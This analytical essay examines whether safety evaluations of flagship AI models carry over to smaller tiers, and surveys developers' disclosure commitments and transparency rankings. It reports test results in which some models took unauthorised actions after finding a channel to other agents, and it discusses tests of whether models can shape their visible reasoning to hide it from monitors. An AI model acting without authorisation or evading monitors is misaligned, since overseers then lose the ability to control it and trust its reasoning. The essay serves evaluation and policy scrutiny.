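The inference budget can change which of two models is stronger. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working exploits, GPT-6 Sol did better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% by using many more tokens, while GPT-6 Sol's best score was 22.1%. OpenAI also found the two roughly level at similar token counts on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score there was 79.1%, though, compared with 66.3% for GPT-6 Sol.

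When a developer argues that a larger tier's safety case carries over to a smaller tier, the tiers' best scores are more relevant than their scores at equal token counts, because an attacker can choose the setting. But even the best scores are measured only up to some budget, and a cheap smaller tier can match the larger one through repeated attempts. The developer therefore has to compare the smaller tier, at the largest budget a serious attacker would pay for, with the larger tier at the budget its safety case covers.

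The comparison also has to cover each danger separately. OpenAI's biology tests for its Critical threshold gave these results:

| Test | Critical threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus's outer shell | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Function of the SHP2 protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
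| Co-evolution of phages and plasmids (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

No model reached the threshold on any test, but each of the three came first on at least one. Anyone who ranked the models by general ability would have expected Astra, the flagship, to come first on every test. GPT-6 Sol's two leads over Astra are tiny and may be noise, but they make it hard to claim without testing that the smaller tier is weaker in every respect.

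Specialised training could produce much larger reversals. A developer that trains a small model heavily on security work, perhaps for a cheap code-review product, could make it better at hacking than a larger general model, though still worse at everything else. Customers who can retrain a small tier on their own data could do the same.

The developer also has to compare the tiers with their safeguards off. TechSpot (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 60.9%. The gap probably comes from the safeguards, apart from chance variation between runs.

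### A case where the argument holds and one where it fails

Suppose an attempt at a hacking task costs $5 with a developer's large tier and $0.50 with its small tier. The developer's safety case for the large tier assumes an attacker who spends $100 on each task. Both tiers have the same safeguards and kinds of customers.

In case A, the developer trained the small tier on ordinary data. In case B, it also trained the model to find bugs. All the figures are invented:

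| Result with safeguards off | Large tier | Small tier, case A | Small tier, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark score | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Hacking tasks solved in one attempt | 20% | 5% | 12% |
| Hacking tasks solved for $100 each | 32% | 14% | 41% |
| Hacking tasks solved for $200 each | 34% | 15% | 46% |

In case A, the developer can rely on the large tier's safety case for hacking, because the small tier is far behind and doubling the budget adds only one percentage point to its score. If every further doubling also added one point, an attacker would have to spend about $26 million per task to reach 32%.

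In case B, the argument fails because the small tier solves more hacking tasks than the large one for the same money, even though it does worse on the general benchmark and in a single attempt. The share of hacking tasks solved at a fixed total cost distinguishes the two cases, and a developer that compared only single attempts would have approved both.

The small tier in case B needs its own safety case for cybersecurity. It might still rely on the large tier's documents for biology, if its biology results look like those in case A.

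### Safeguards, behaviour and numbers of users

OpenAI tested how often its models respond safely to severe biology requests without the classifiers that also protect the finished product. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol both responded safely 99.8% of the time. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest tier, responded safely 98.5% of the time, so it failed 7.5 times as often as Astra. Luna still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94.3%, so its refusals can look weak or strong depending on which model the developer uses for comparison.

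For cybersecurity, OpenAI had to show that Sol and Luna were below the Critical level, because it gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Showing that they were no more capable than Astra would not have been enough. Astra is at the Critical level, and OpenAI considers it safe to sell only with safeguards appropriate to that level.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. On an internal test that uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Astra's success rate was 31.5%, Sol's was at most 5.5%, and Luna completed no challenges. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while Sol and Luna each succeeded on one.

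Good behaviour is harder to carry over. In one alignment test, models could come across a message board where other agents seemed to be talking. Among the runs in which they found it, the models behaved as follows:

| Model | Tried to communicate | Took a specified unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

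A developer that wants to rely on a model's good behaviour has to test that model. GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Astra but took unauthorised actions that Astra did not. Luna, the weakest of the GPT-6 models, behaved best, although it found the board less often (76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the others).

Smaller tiers can also have far more users. In August 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Luna to everyone on ChatGPT's free plan and removed the rate limit on text conversations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). The effect of volume depends on this product:

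expected harm = harmful requests × share that gets through × chance that an answer leads to harm

Suppose a large tier receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, 0.2% get through, and each answer has a 1% chance of leading to harm. The expected number of harmful events is 0.2. A small tier receives 200,000 such requests, 1.5% get through, and its answers are only a tenth as useful. The expected number is 3, or fifteen times as many. (The shares that get through are Astra's and Luna's failure rates in the biology test. The other figures are invented.)

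This calculation suits harms that add up, such as fraud. It's less relevant to a novel biological weapon, because if a small model can't provide a necessary step, a million requests won't change that. A developer can reasonably ignore volume when it has strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, but not when it relies on safeguards that sometimes fail.

### Which tests did GPT-6 Sol and Luna get?

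In OpenAI's September appendix on the two smaller GPT-6 tiers, Sol got nearly the full set of tests and Luna got fewer:

| Area | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tests for the High threshold | Tested | Tested |
| Biology tests for the Critical threshold | Tested | Not required |
| Hacking tests | Tested | Tested |
| AI self-improvement tests | Tested | Tested |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Tested | Tested |
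| Simulated use on internal coding tasks | Tested on 50,319 tasks | No result reported |
| Control over its own chain of thought | Tested | Omitted |
| Evading monitors | Tested | No result reported |

OpenAI explains that Luna didn't need the Critical biology tests because it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test. This is the carry-over argument, but it compares Luna with an older flagship instead of a larger tier from the same family. That comparison is sensible because small tiers now often perform about as well as the previous flagship. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for example, describes the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Scoring below GPT-5.6 Sol is also more reassuring than scoring below Astra, which is stronger.

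The reasoning depends on easier tests predicting how models rank on harder ones, but the rankings on the four Critical tests were not very consistent. GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol on two of them and lost on the other two. Luna also exceeded OpenAI's High threshold on two of the four easier tests, so OpenAI can't argue that Luna lacks basic skills in biology. Luna is still very probably below Critical, but the four skipped tests appear to be prediction tasks that software can score, so running them would probably have taken little effort.

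OpenAI says it left Luna out of the tests of chain-of-thought control because it had done so in previous system cards, which is a weaker reason. These tests measure whether a model can shape its visible reasoning when instructed, which would help it hide something from a monitor. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 23.2%. Luna may well score lower than either, but the card gives no figure for it.

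The effort setting used in testing also matters. For its August update to GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings in use, because most people use the models that way. The results give a fair picture of ordinary use but little information about how the models behave at the highest setting. OpenAI also kept the July versions running in its coding and work products under the same names. For a while, "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to two different models, and readers had to check the month to know which results applied.

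### Joint cards and high-budget modes

A joint card works best when the tiers share their weights, as in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because the capability results apply to both without further argument. Conclusions about safety carry over in only one direction. If Mythos would be safe to sell to the general public, so would Fable, but the reverse doesn't follow.

When tiers have different weights, a joint card needs results for each model. Publishing these results together, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, lets readers compare the models.

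Joint cards can be long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about 31 in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, and 17 in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Length is a crude measure, but these counts show that covering two models in one document doesn't have to mean leaving things out.

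Google took a different approach in 2025, when it said alongside the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family. The next report would follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. The drawback was that the first users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google called a "preview", had only the shorter model card. If Google applied the same rule to Gemini 4, one technical report would cover Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and it could appear after all four were in use.

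A high-budget mode may be more capable than the version its developer tested, because it uses more computation. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs GPT-5.5 with additional parallel computation. 4o4 AI, a website that summarised the GPT-5.5 system card, quotes OpenAI as saying it tested Pro separately only "in certain cases", where the parallel computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. In other cases, readers have to assume that GPT-5.5's results also apply to Pro.

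This policy saves effort where extra computation clearly makes no difference, such as in a model's tone with teenagers. But OpenAI has to predict where it will make a difference before running the test. Separate tests should be routine for hacking and biology, where parallel attempts are an obvious way to get better results.

GPT-5.6 Sol came with a similar option. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026) describes a new "max" effort setting and an "ultra" mode in which the model uses sub-agents for complex work. A test of one copy of Sol at maximum effort would not show what several copies could do together.

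### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". At the time, OpenAI was promoting it as better than GPT-4o, especially at coding.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main way to be open about safety testing, although companies published them voluntarily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more important, since a more capable model can pose more risk.

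When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, gave a fuller explanation, saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, which had a system card. This is a reasonable start to a carry-over argument, but general intelligence is the wrong comparison for the reasons above, and OpenAI did not publish o3's card until two days after GPT-4.1 went on sale. In April, OpenAI could have compared GPT-4.1 with an earlier model such as o1, but it would have needed to publish the comparison.

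OpenAI also opened a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a page of regularly updated results for nine models, covering harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions. These results are useful for comparing how models behave, but they don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

I think GPT-4.1 itself was probably low-risk.

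None of the critics identified a specific danger in the model. A two-page comparison with an already tested model would have taken very little work and addressed most of their objections.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a version of the carry-over argument. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on each of their most advanced models, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. They can report less about a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

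To serve as a reference, a model must have gone through the full risk assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model then qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
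- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or circumstances of use that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to believe the risk is higher.

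The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

| Duty | Does it apply to a similarly safe or safer model? |
|---|---|
| Model Report to the AI Office, with reasons why the risk is acceptable | Yes, and it must justify the comparison |
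| Testing by independent outsiders before release | No |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | No |
| Updated report every six months for the most capable models | No, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | No |

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The speaker says that if the company can show Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do specifically for them. This is broadly right, but the company still has to explain to the AI Office why Sonnet and Haiku qualify for this lighter treatment.

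The conditions address several of the failures above. A small tier with specialised hacking skills would not qualify for cybersecurity risk because of its benchmark results, though it could still qualify for biological risk. Benchmark testing must follow the Code's rules on elicitation, which include adapting the amount of computation used. The Code also lists the number of users as a possible source of risk, so a developer would have to consider whether a cheap tier would still qualify if given away.

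Applying the test to GPT-6 Luna, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, requires judgement. Luna scores lower than Sol on OpenAI's High biology tests and on the main hacking tests. But in a test of cybersecurity conversations drawn from real use, Luna responded safely 95.1% of the time, compared with 98.3% for Sol. No benchmark can determine whether Luna's weaker skills make up for its weaker refusals, so somebody would have to decide.

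High-budget modes get stricter treatment. The Code lists an increase in inference computation that materially changes what a model can do as one example of a reason to update a report. If the change undermines the original justification, the developer has to complete the update before putting the new mode on sale.

The exemption from publishing is the weakest part of this provision. Outsiders need the developer's comparison of the two models to judge whether the smaller one deserves lighter treatment, but only the AI Office is sure to see it. The exemption also saves the developer little work, because the developer has already written the justification and would only need to remove sensitive details before publishing it.

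### What a shorter report would cost

Full reports for minor tiers are burdensome mainly because expert exercises, outside testing and serious jailbreaking attempts take up people's time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation, whereas OpenAI added Sol and Luna to the GPT-6 family only 19 days after announcing Astra. Testers can work on several models at once, but few people are qualified, and testing weak tiers leaves them less time for strong ones. Requiring full reports for every tier might also encourage developers to test each one superficially.

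Automated tests, by contrast, mostly require computation once a developer has built them for its flagship, and smaller models need little of it. These tests would catch the specialised model in case B. Their results also provide a baseline for later releases. OpenAI could skip the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna only because it had results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Without such baselines, small differences can accumulate. If a developer compared each new tier with the previous one and accepted a 2% increase in capability, the tenth new tier would be about 22% more capable than the fully assessed model. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full process, and developers elsewhere could follow the same rule.

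A reasonable minimum for a smaller tier is a short public supplement to the larger tier's documents. It would name the reference model and give both models' results in each dangerous field at the same total cost, with safeguards off. It would also describe the smaller tier's safeguards and expected users, and list any tests the developer skipped, with reasons. OpenAI's appendix on Sol and Luna already contains much of this. A tier that fails the comparison in one field would need a full report and safety case for that field. A tier whose safety depends on the model's good behaviour would need its own alignment tests, however small it is.

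## What do developers promise, and what do they publish?

Developers have promised more about testing models before release than about publishing the results by then. Most of their commitments to publish set no deadline, and the company usually decides which releases they cover. Developers sometimes publish more than they promised and sometimes far less.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The full text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. In it the companies promise to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

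- the company's safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them
- significant limitations that affect what the model is suitable for
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model is fit to deploy

A document with all of this would be a fairly complete capability report, though not a safety case. The companies set no deadline for it. A September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* repeats the reporting promise.

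The promise covers only models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among its examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. On the first reading, almost every tier now on sale is within scope, including small ones such as GPT-6 Luna. On the second, a smaller tier rarely is, because the larger tier of the same family is usually more powerful. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, which looks like a broken promise on the first reading but probably isn't one on the second.

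The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California and the European Union have since passed laws on the subject, so a company could argue that its promise has lapsed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a second set of commitments. The signatories included xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a collection of AI policy documents, contains the full list. The companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

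The Seoul signatories also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they do this. A company can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. The 2023 text had no exception for commercial information. But the Seoul signatories also promised to share what they can't publish with trusted outsiders, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

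The Seoul text therefore commits companies to assessing a model before deployment but sets no deadline for publishing the results. A company could test a model thoroughly, release it, and publish the results a year later without breaking the commitment.

Each company's promise to publish a safety framework did have a deadline, the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. So by METR's count, more than a third of the signatories still had no published framework about ten months after the deadline.

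METR also compared the twelve frameworks and found nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Publishing test results before release is not among them. Only seven of the frameworks commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing.

### OpenAI's "major deployments"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific. For "major deployments", it commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category of danger it tracks, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context that was decisive. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. Publishing the reasoning is a valuable addition to the 2023 commitments because it lets readers disagree with the decision as well as the test results.

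The disclosure promise doesn't define "major". OpenAI is much clearer about which deployments have to go through its internal process:

- every frontier model it plans to release externally
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer apply
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

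OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A new agent for staff could therefore need a full internal report without being a "major deployment" that the company has to tell the public about.

When OpenAI introduced this version of the framework in April 2025, it said it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". This commitment depends on what counts as a frontier model, and OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1, released that same month, to be one.

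Under the framework, if OpenAI distils or fine-tunes a model from one that it has found to be below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This rule now applies to fewer models, because OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, so a model distilled from any of them doesn't qualify.

OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" allow other reasons.

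In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new document, OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". This improves on a promise with no date, but outsiders still get the evidence on the same day as the model, with no time to examine it first.

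The same document describes something close to a safety case. Before OpenAI approves a model, it writes down why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It doesn't promise to publish this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases for training. OpenAI is working on a framework for these safety cases but hasn't promised to publish the cases themselves.

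OpenAI also commits to checking its most capable models every six months, but only to decide whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than one OpenAI has already assessed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception is sensible when the new model arrives on time, but if the release slips, people could go on using the old model under an outdated report.

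In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model got there. In August 2026 the company was still rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and the announcement linked to the April 2025 post about the framework. OpenAI didn't break a promise, since it had only stated an expectation, but it apparently assessed its most dangerous model so far under rules it had planned to revise first.

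OpenAI's clearest disclosure promise applies if it lowers its own requirements because a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, which may never happen. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information that supports its claim that they are. This promise specifies both when OpenAI must disclose and what it must disclose, which suggests that OpenAI could make its ordinary reporting promise equally specific.

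### Anthropic's reports at fixed intervals

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. The first two came out in February and August. Anthropic also issues a system card with each major model.

The main advantage of a fixed interval is that the company can't avoid a report by calling a release minor. It also covers models that never go on sale. The August report included the unreleased Model 2, which a promise based on public releases would not have covered.

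The main disadvantage is delay. If Anthropic always took 30 days to publish, as it did in August, the first risk report covering a model finished just after the cut-off would come up to four months later at the shortest interval between reports, and up to seven months later at the longest. If models were finished at evenly spaced times, the average delay would be two and a half to four months.

That is a long time at the current pace of releases. Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all went on sale after the August report. Their system cards provide some of the missing information, but a reader has to combine the changes they list with a redacted argument about older models.

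In the same rewrite, Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges the company to reverse this, and finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes make publication more important, because outsiders need to see the evidence when a company judges for itself whether its conditions for pausing have been met.

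The different promises cover different models:

| Promise | New flagship | Cheaper tier released later | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments | Yes, if it beats the frontier | Depends on which frontier counts | No |
| 2024 commitments | Yes | Only if it matches the most advanced models | Yes, with no date for publication |
| OpenAI's "major deployments" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
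| Anthropic's risk reports | Yes, possibly months later | Yes, but briefly | Yes |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the wording of its commitments did not clearly require. But customers who rely on such an appendix have no assurance that OpenAI will publish one for the next small tier.

### How the developers compare

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have safety frameworks, but these mostly cover thresholds and safeguards. The companies' clearest promises about public reports are still the shared ones from 2023 and 2024. In the table below, "none known" means neither the surveys of these companies nor their own main safety documents mention a published safety case.

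| Developer | Promised document | Trigger and timing | Public safety argument | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions | Joint system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Test results and reasons for deploying | "Major deployments"; details at launch | Reasons, but no full safety case known | System card for GPT-6.2 (November 2026) |
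| Google DeepMind | Report on capabilities, limits and safety tests | "Significant" public releases; no date | None known | Model cards; the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) was late |
| Meta | Same as Google DeepMind | Same as Google DeepMind | None known | No technical report for Llama 4 (2025) |
| xAI | Report on capabilities and limits | Frontier models; no date | None known | Extensive model card for Grok 4.6 (August 2026) |
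| Mistral | Same as xAI | Same as xAI | None known | Specifications of Mistral Large 4 (2026) |
| Z.ai | Same as xAI | Same as xAI | None known | No safety framework |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | None known | None known | None known | No safety framework |

The Google and Meta entries describe model generations that the companies have since replaced, so they are weaker evidence of current practice than the Anthropic and OpenAI entries.

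xAI has changed the most. In Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a newsletter article about comparing models, Grok 4.6 is the first Grok model with any extensive model card. xAI's framework is less reassuring. METR quotes a passage in which the company describes the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. A company can keep a promise like that by doing nothing. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so even a very good model card might have no effect on what the company releases.

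A signed commitment can have little effect without enforcement. Mistral and Z.ai both agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and in July 2026 the Institute was still urging them to do so. Alibaba has no framework either, but the Institute credits it with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. A company can evidently publish useful results without having promised to, but then nobody can hold it to publishing them again.

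### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 are the best-known case of late publication. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that both were significantly delayed, and that British lawmakers questioned Google about its public commitments to release them. Google called the early version of the model a "preview".

Both sides had a reasonable reading of the commitments. People outside the company could use the preview, so it was a public release in the ordinary sense. But neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text sets a deadline for publication, so Google could say it had been slow but had not broken a promise.

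The "preview" label matters because a preview can last for months, and people can misuse the model during that time. If a developer promised to publish a report by the first day outsiders could use a model, it couldn't delay the report by delaying the official launch.

The main surveys of AI companies' transparency don't include the dates of Google's later cards, so they don't show whether its timing has changed. Measuring this only requires comparing the date when outsiders first had access to a model with the date when its card appeared. Developers could put both dates on the card's first page.

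### What the surveys measure

Four surveys give a broader picture, though each measures something different. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted safety results published by Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express. The Future of Life Institute graded companies' overall safety practices. Stanford HAI scored how open companies are about their models in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

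| Survey | Run by | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Technology research firm in California | Checked 857 models released by nine Chinese developers since 2021 | 3.6% had published safety results |
| Future of Life Institute | Nonprofit focused on large-scale risks | Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators | From C+ (Anthropic) to F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) |
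| Stanford HAI | Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT | Scored 13 companies out of 100 | Average of 40 |
| Stelling and colleagues | SaferAI, which works on AI risk management | Scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria | Median of 18% |

SemiAnalysis comes closest to measuring how often developers publish before release. It counted a model only if the developer had published a specific result for that model, such as a test of jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety didn't count. Of the 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 met this standard. Developers published results at or before launch for only nine of them, or 1.1% of all 857 models, and after launch for the other 22, or about 70% of the 31.

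SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with information that was too general or that the researchers couldn't match to one model. The companies may have run many more tests in private.

These percentages depend on how many minor models a company releases. A developer that publishes results for its flagship but not for nine small variants would be counted as disclosing results for 10% of its models, even though it covered the one that matters most. The report also gives no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't show how far behind the Chinese companies are. The percentage for OpenAI or Google might also be low, especially if the count went back to 2021.

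SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. Small variants can't distort this finding because it concerns only the strongest models.

In its index, the Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. These grades have little to do with capability reports. They are based on ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the Institute's survey.

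The grades for risk assessment are more relevant, because they concern tests that companies have actually run on their flagship models:

| Grade for risk assessment | Companies |
|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Meta |
| D− | xAI |
| F | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral |

The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the Institute publishes only the average of their grades. Readers can't tell whether all seven reviewers agreed on a C+ or some gave an A and others an F. The grades cover evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so xAI's grade doesn't reflect its card for Grok 4.6.

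Stanford's December 2025 index covers a much wider range of subjects, including training data, computation and economic impact. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company can score well on the index and still publish little about how it would handle a dangerous model. IBM was one of the Seoul signatories that METR did not list as having a safety framework.

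The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. If the newcomers averaged 20 points (an invented figure), the other nine would have averaged 49, and the newcomers would account for half of the fall. Some of the decline is probably real, because new criteria alone seem unlikely to explain drops as large as Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18.

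Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding and the field is young. It is fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies have already shown to be possible. A company that adopted the best practice from these frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

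The paper is also the most useful of the four on how companies word their commitments. Most companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and often leave unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are currently more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

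They also note that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The criteria come from earlier work by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues. Campos is also an author of this paper, so SaferAI was partly measuring companies against its own proposal. The paper dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic's score may no longer apply.

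### Why length is a poor measure

In 2025, Anthropic's card for two models was seven times as long as Google's card for one. Such differences have little to do with what a reader can learn, though critics sometimes treat them as a measure of openness. The exception is a very short card, since two pages can't describe a serious programme of testing.

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words each, or just over two hours of reading. Few customers or legislators will spend that long on one model, so important results can be public and still go unnoticed.

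Some cards consist mostly of benchmark scores, which help to sell the model, while others deal mostly with safety tests or the decision to deploy. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different effort settings, software or subsets of the tasks. A longer card adds very little if its extra scores can't be compared with those of other models.

A few missing details can matter more than all those pages. Consider two invented reports on whether a model can write a working exploit:

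| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 150 pages | 12 pages |
| Result | "The model did not reach our threshold" | 0 of 400 attempts succeeded |
| Token limit | Not stated | 5 million per attempt |
| Safeguards during the test | Not stated | Off |
| Date of publication | Three weeks after release | One week before release |

Report B is far more useful because a reader can work out how much the failures prove and has time to object. The test behind Report A could be weak, or it could be excellent but badly described.

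A better measure of disclosure would check whether developers published the budget and number of attempts, results with safeguards off, and the reasons for the decision, all before outsiders could use the model. SemiAnalysis's count is a simple version of this, since it records whether a specific result exists and when it appeared. Companies can learn to satisfy a checklist with poor tests, but if the budget is stated, readers can at least see that a test is poor. They can't tell this from a long report that omits the budget.

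### Reasons for withholding results

Developers defend their omissions mainly by citing misuse, security and competition. How convincing each reason is depends on what they left out.

The 2023 commitments already covered the risk of misuse, since developers were expected to publish dangerous-capability results only where publication was responsible. That risk is a strong reason to withhold a transcript in which a model solves a difficult step in making a pathogen, but a weak reason to withhold the token limit or the number of attempts, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from those figures about how to make a weapon.

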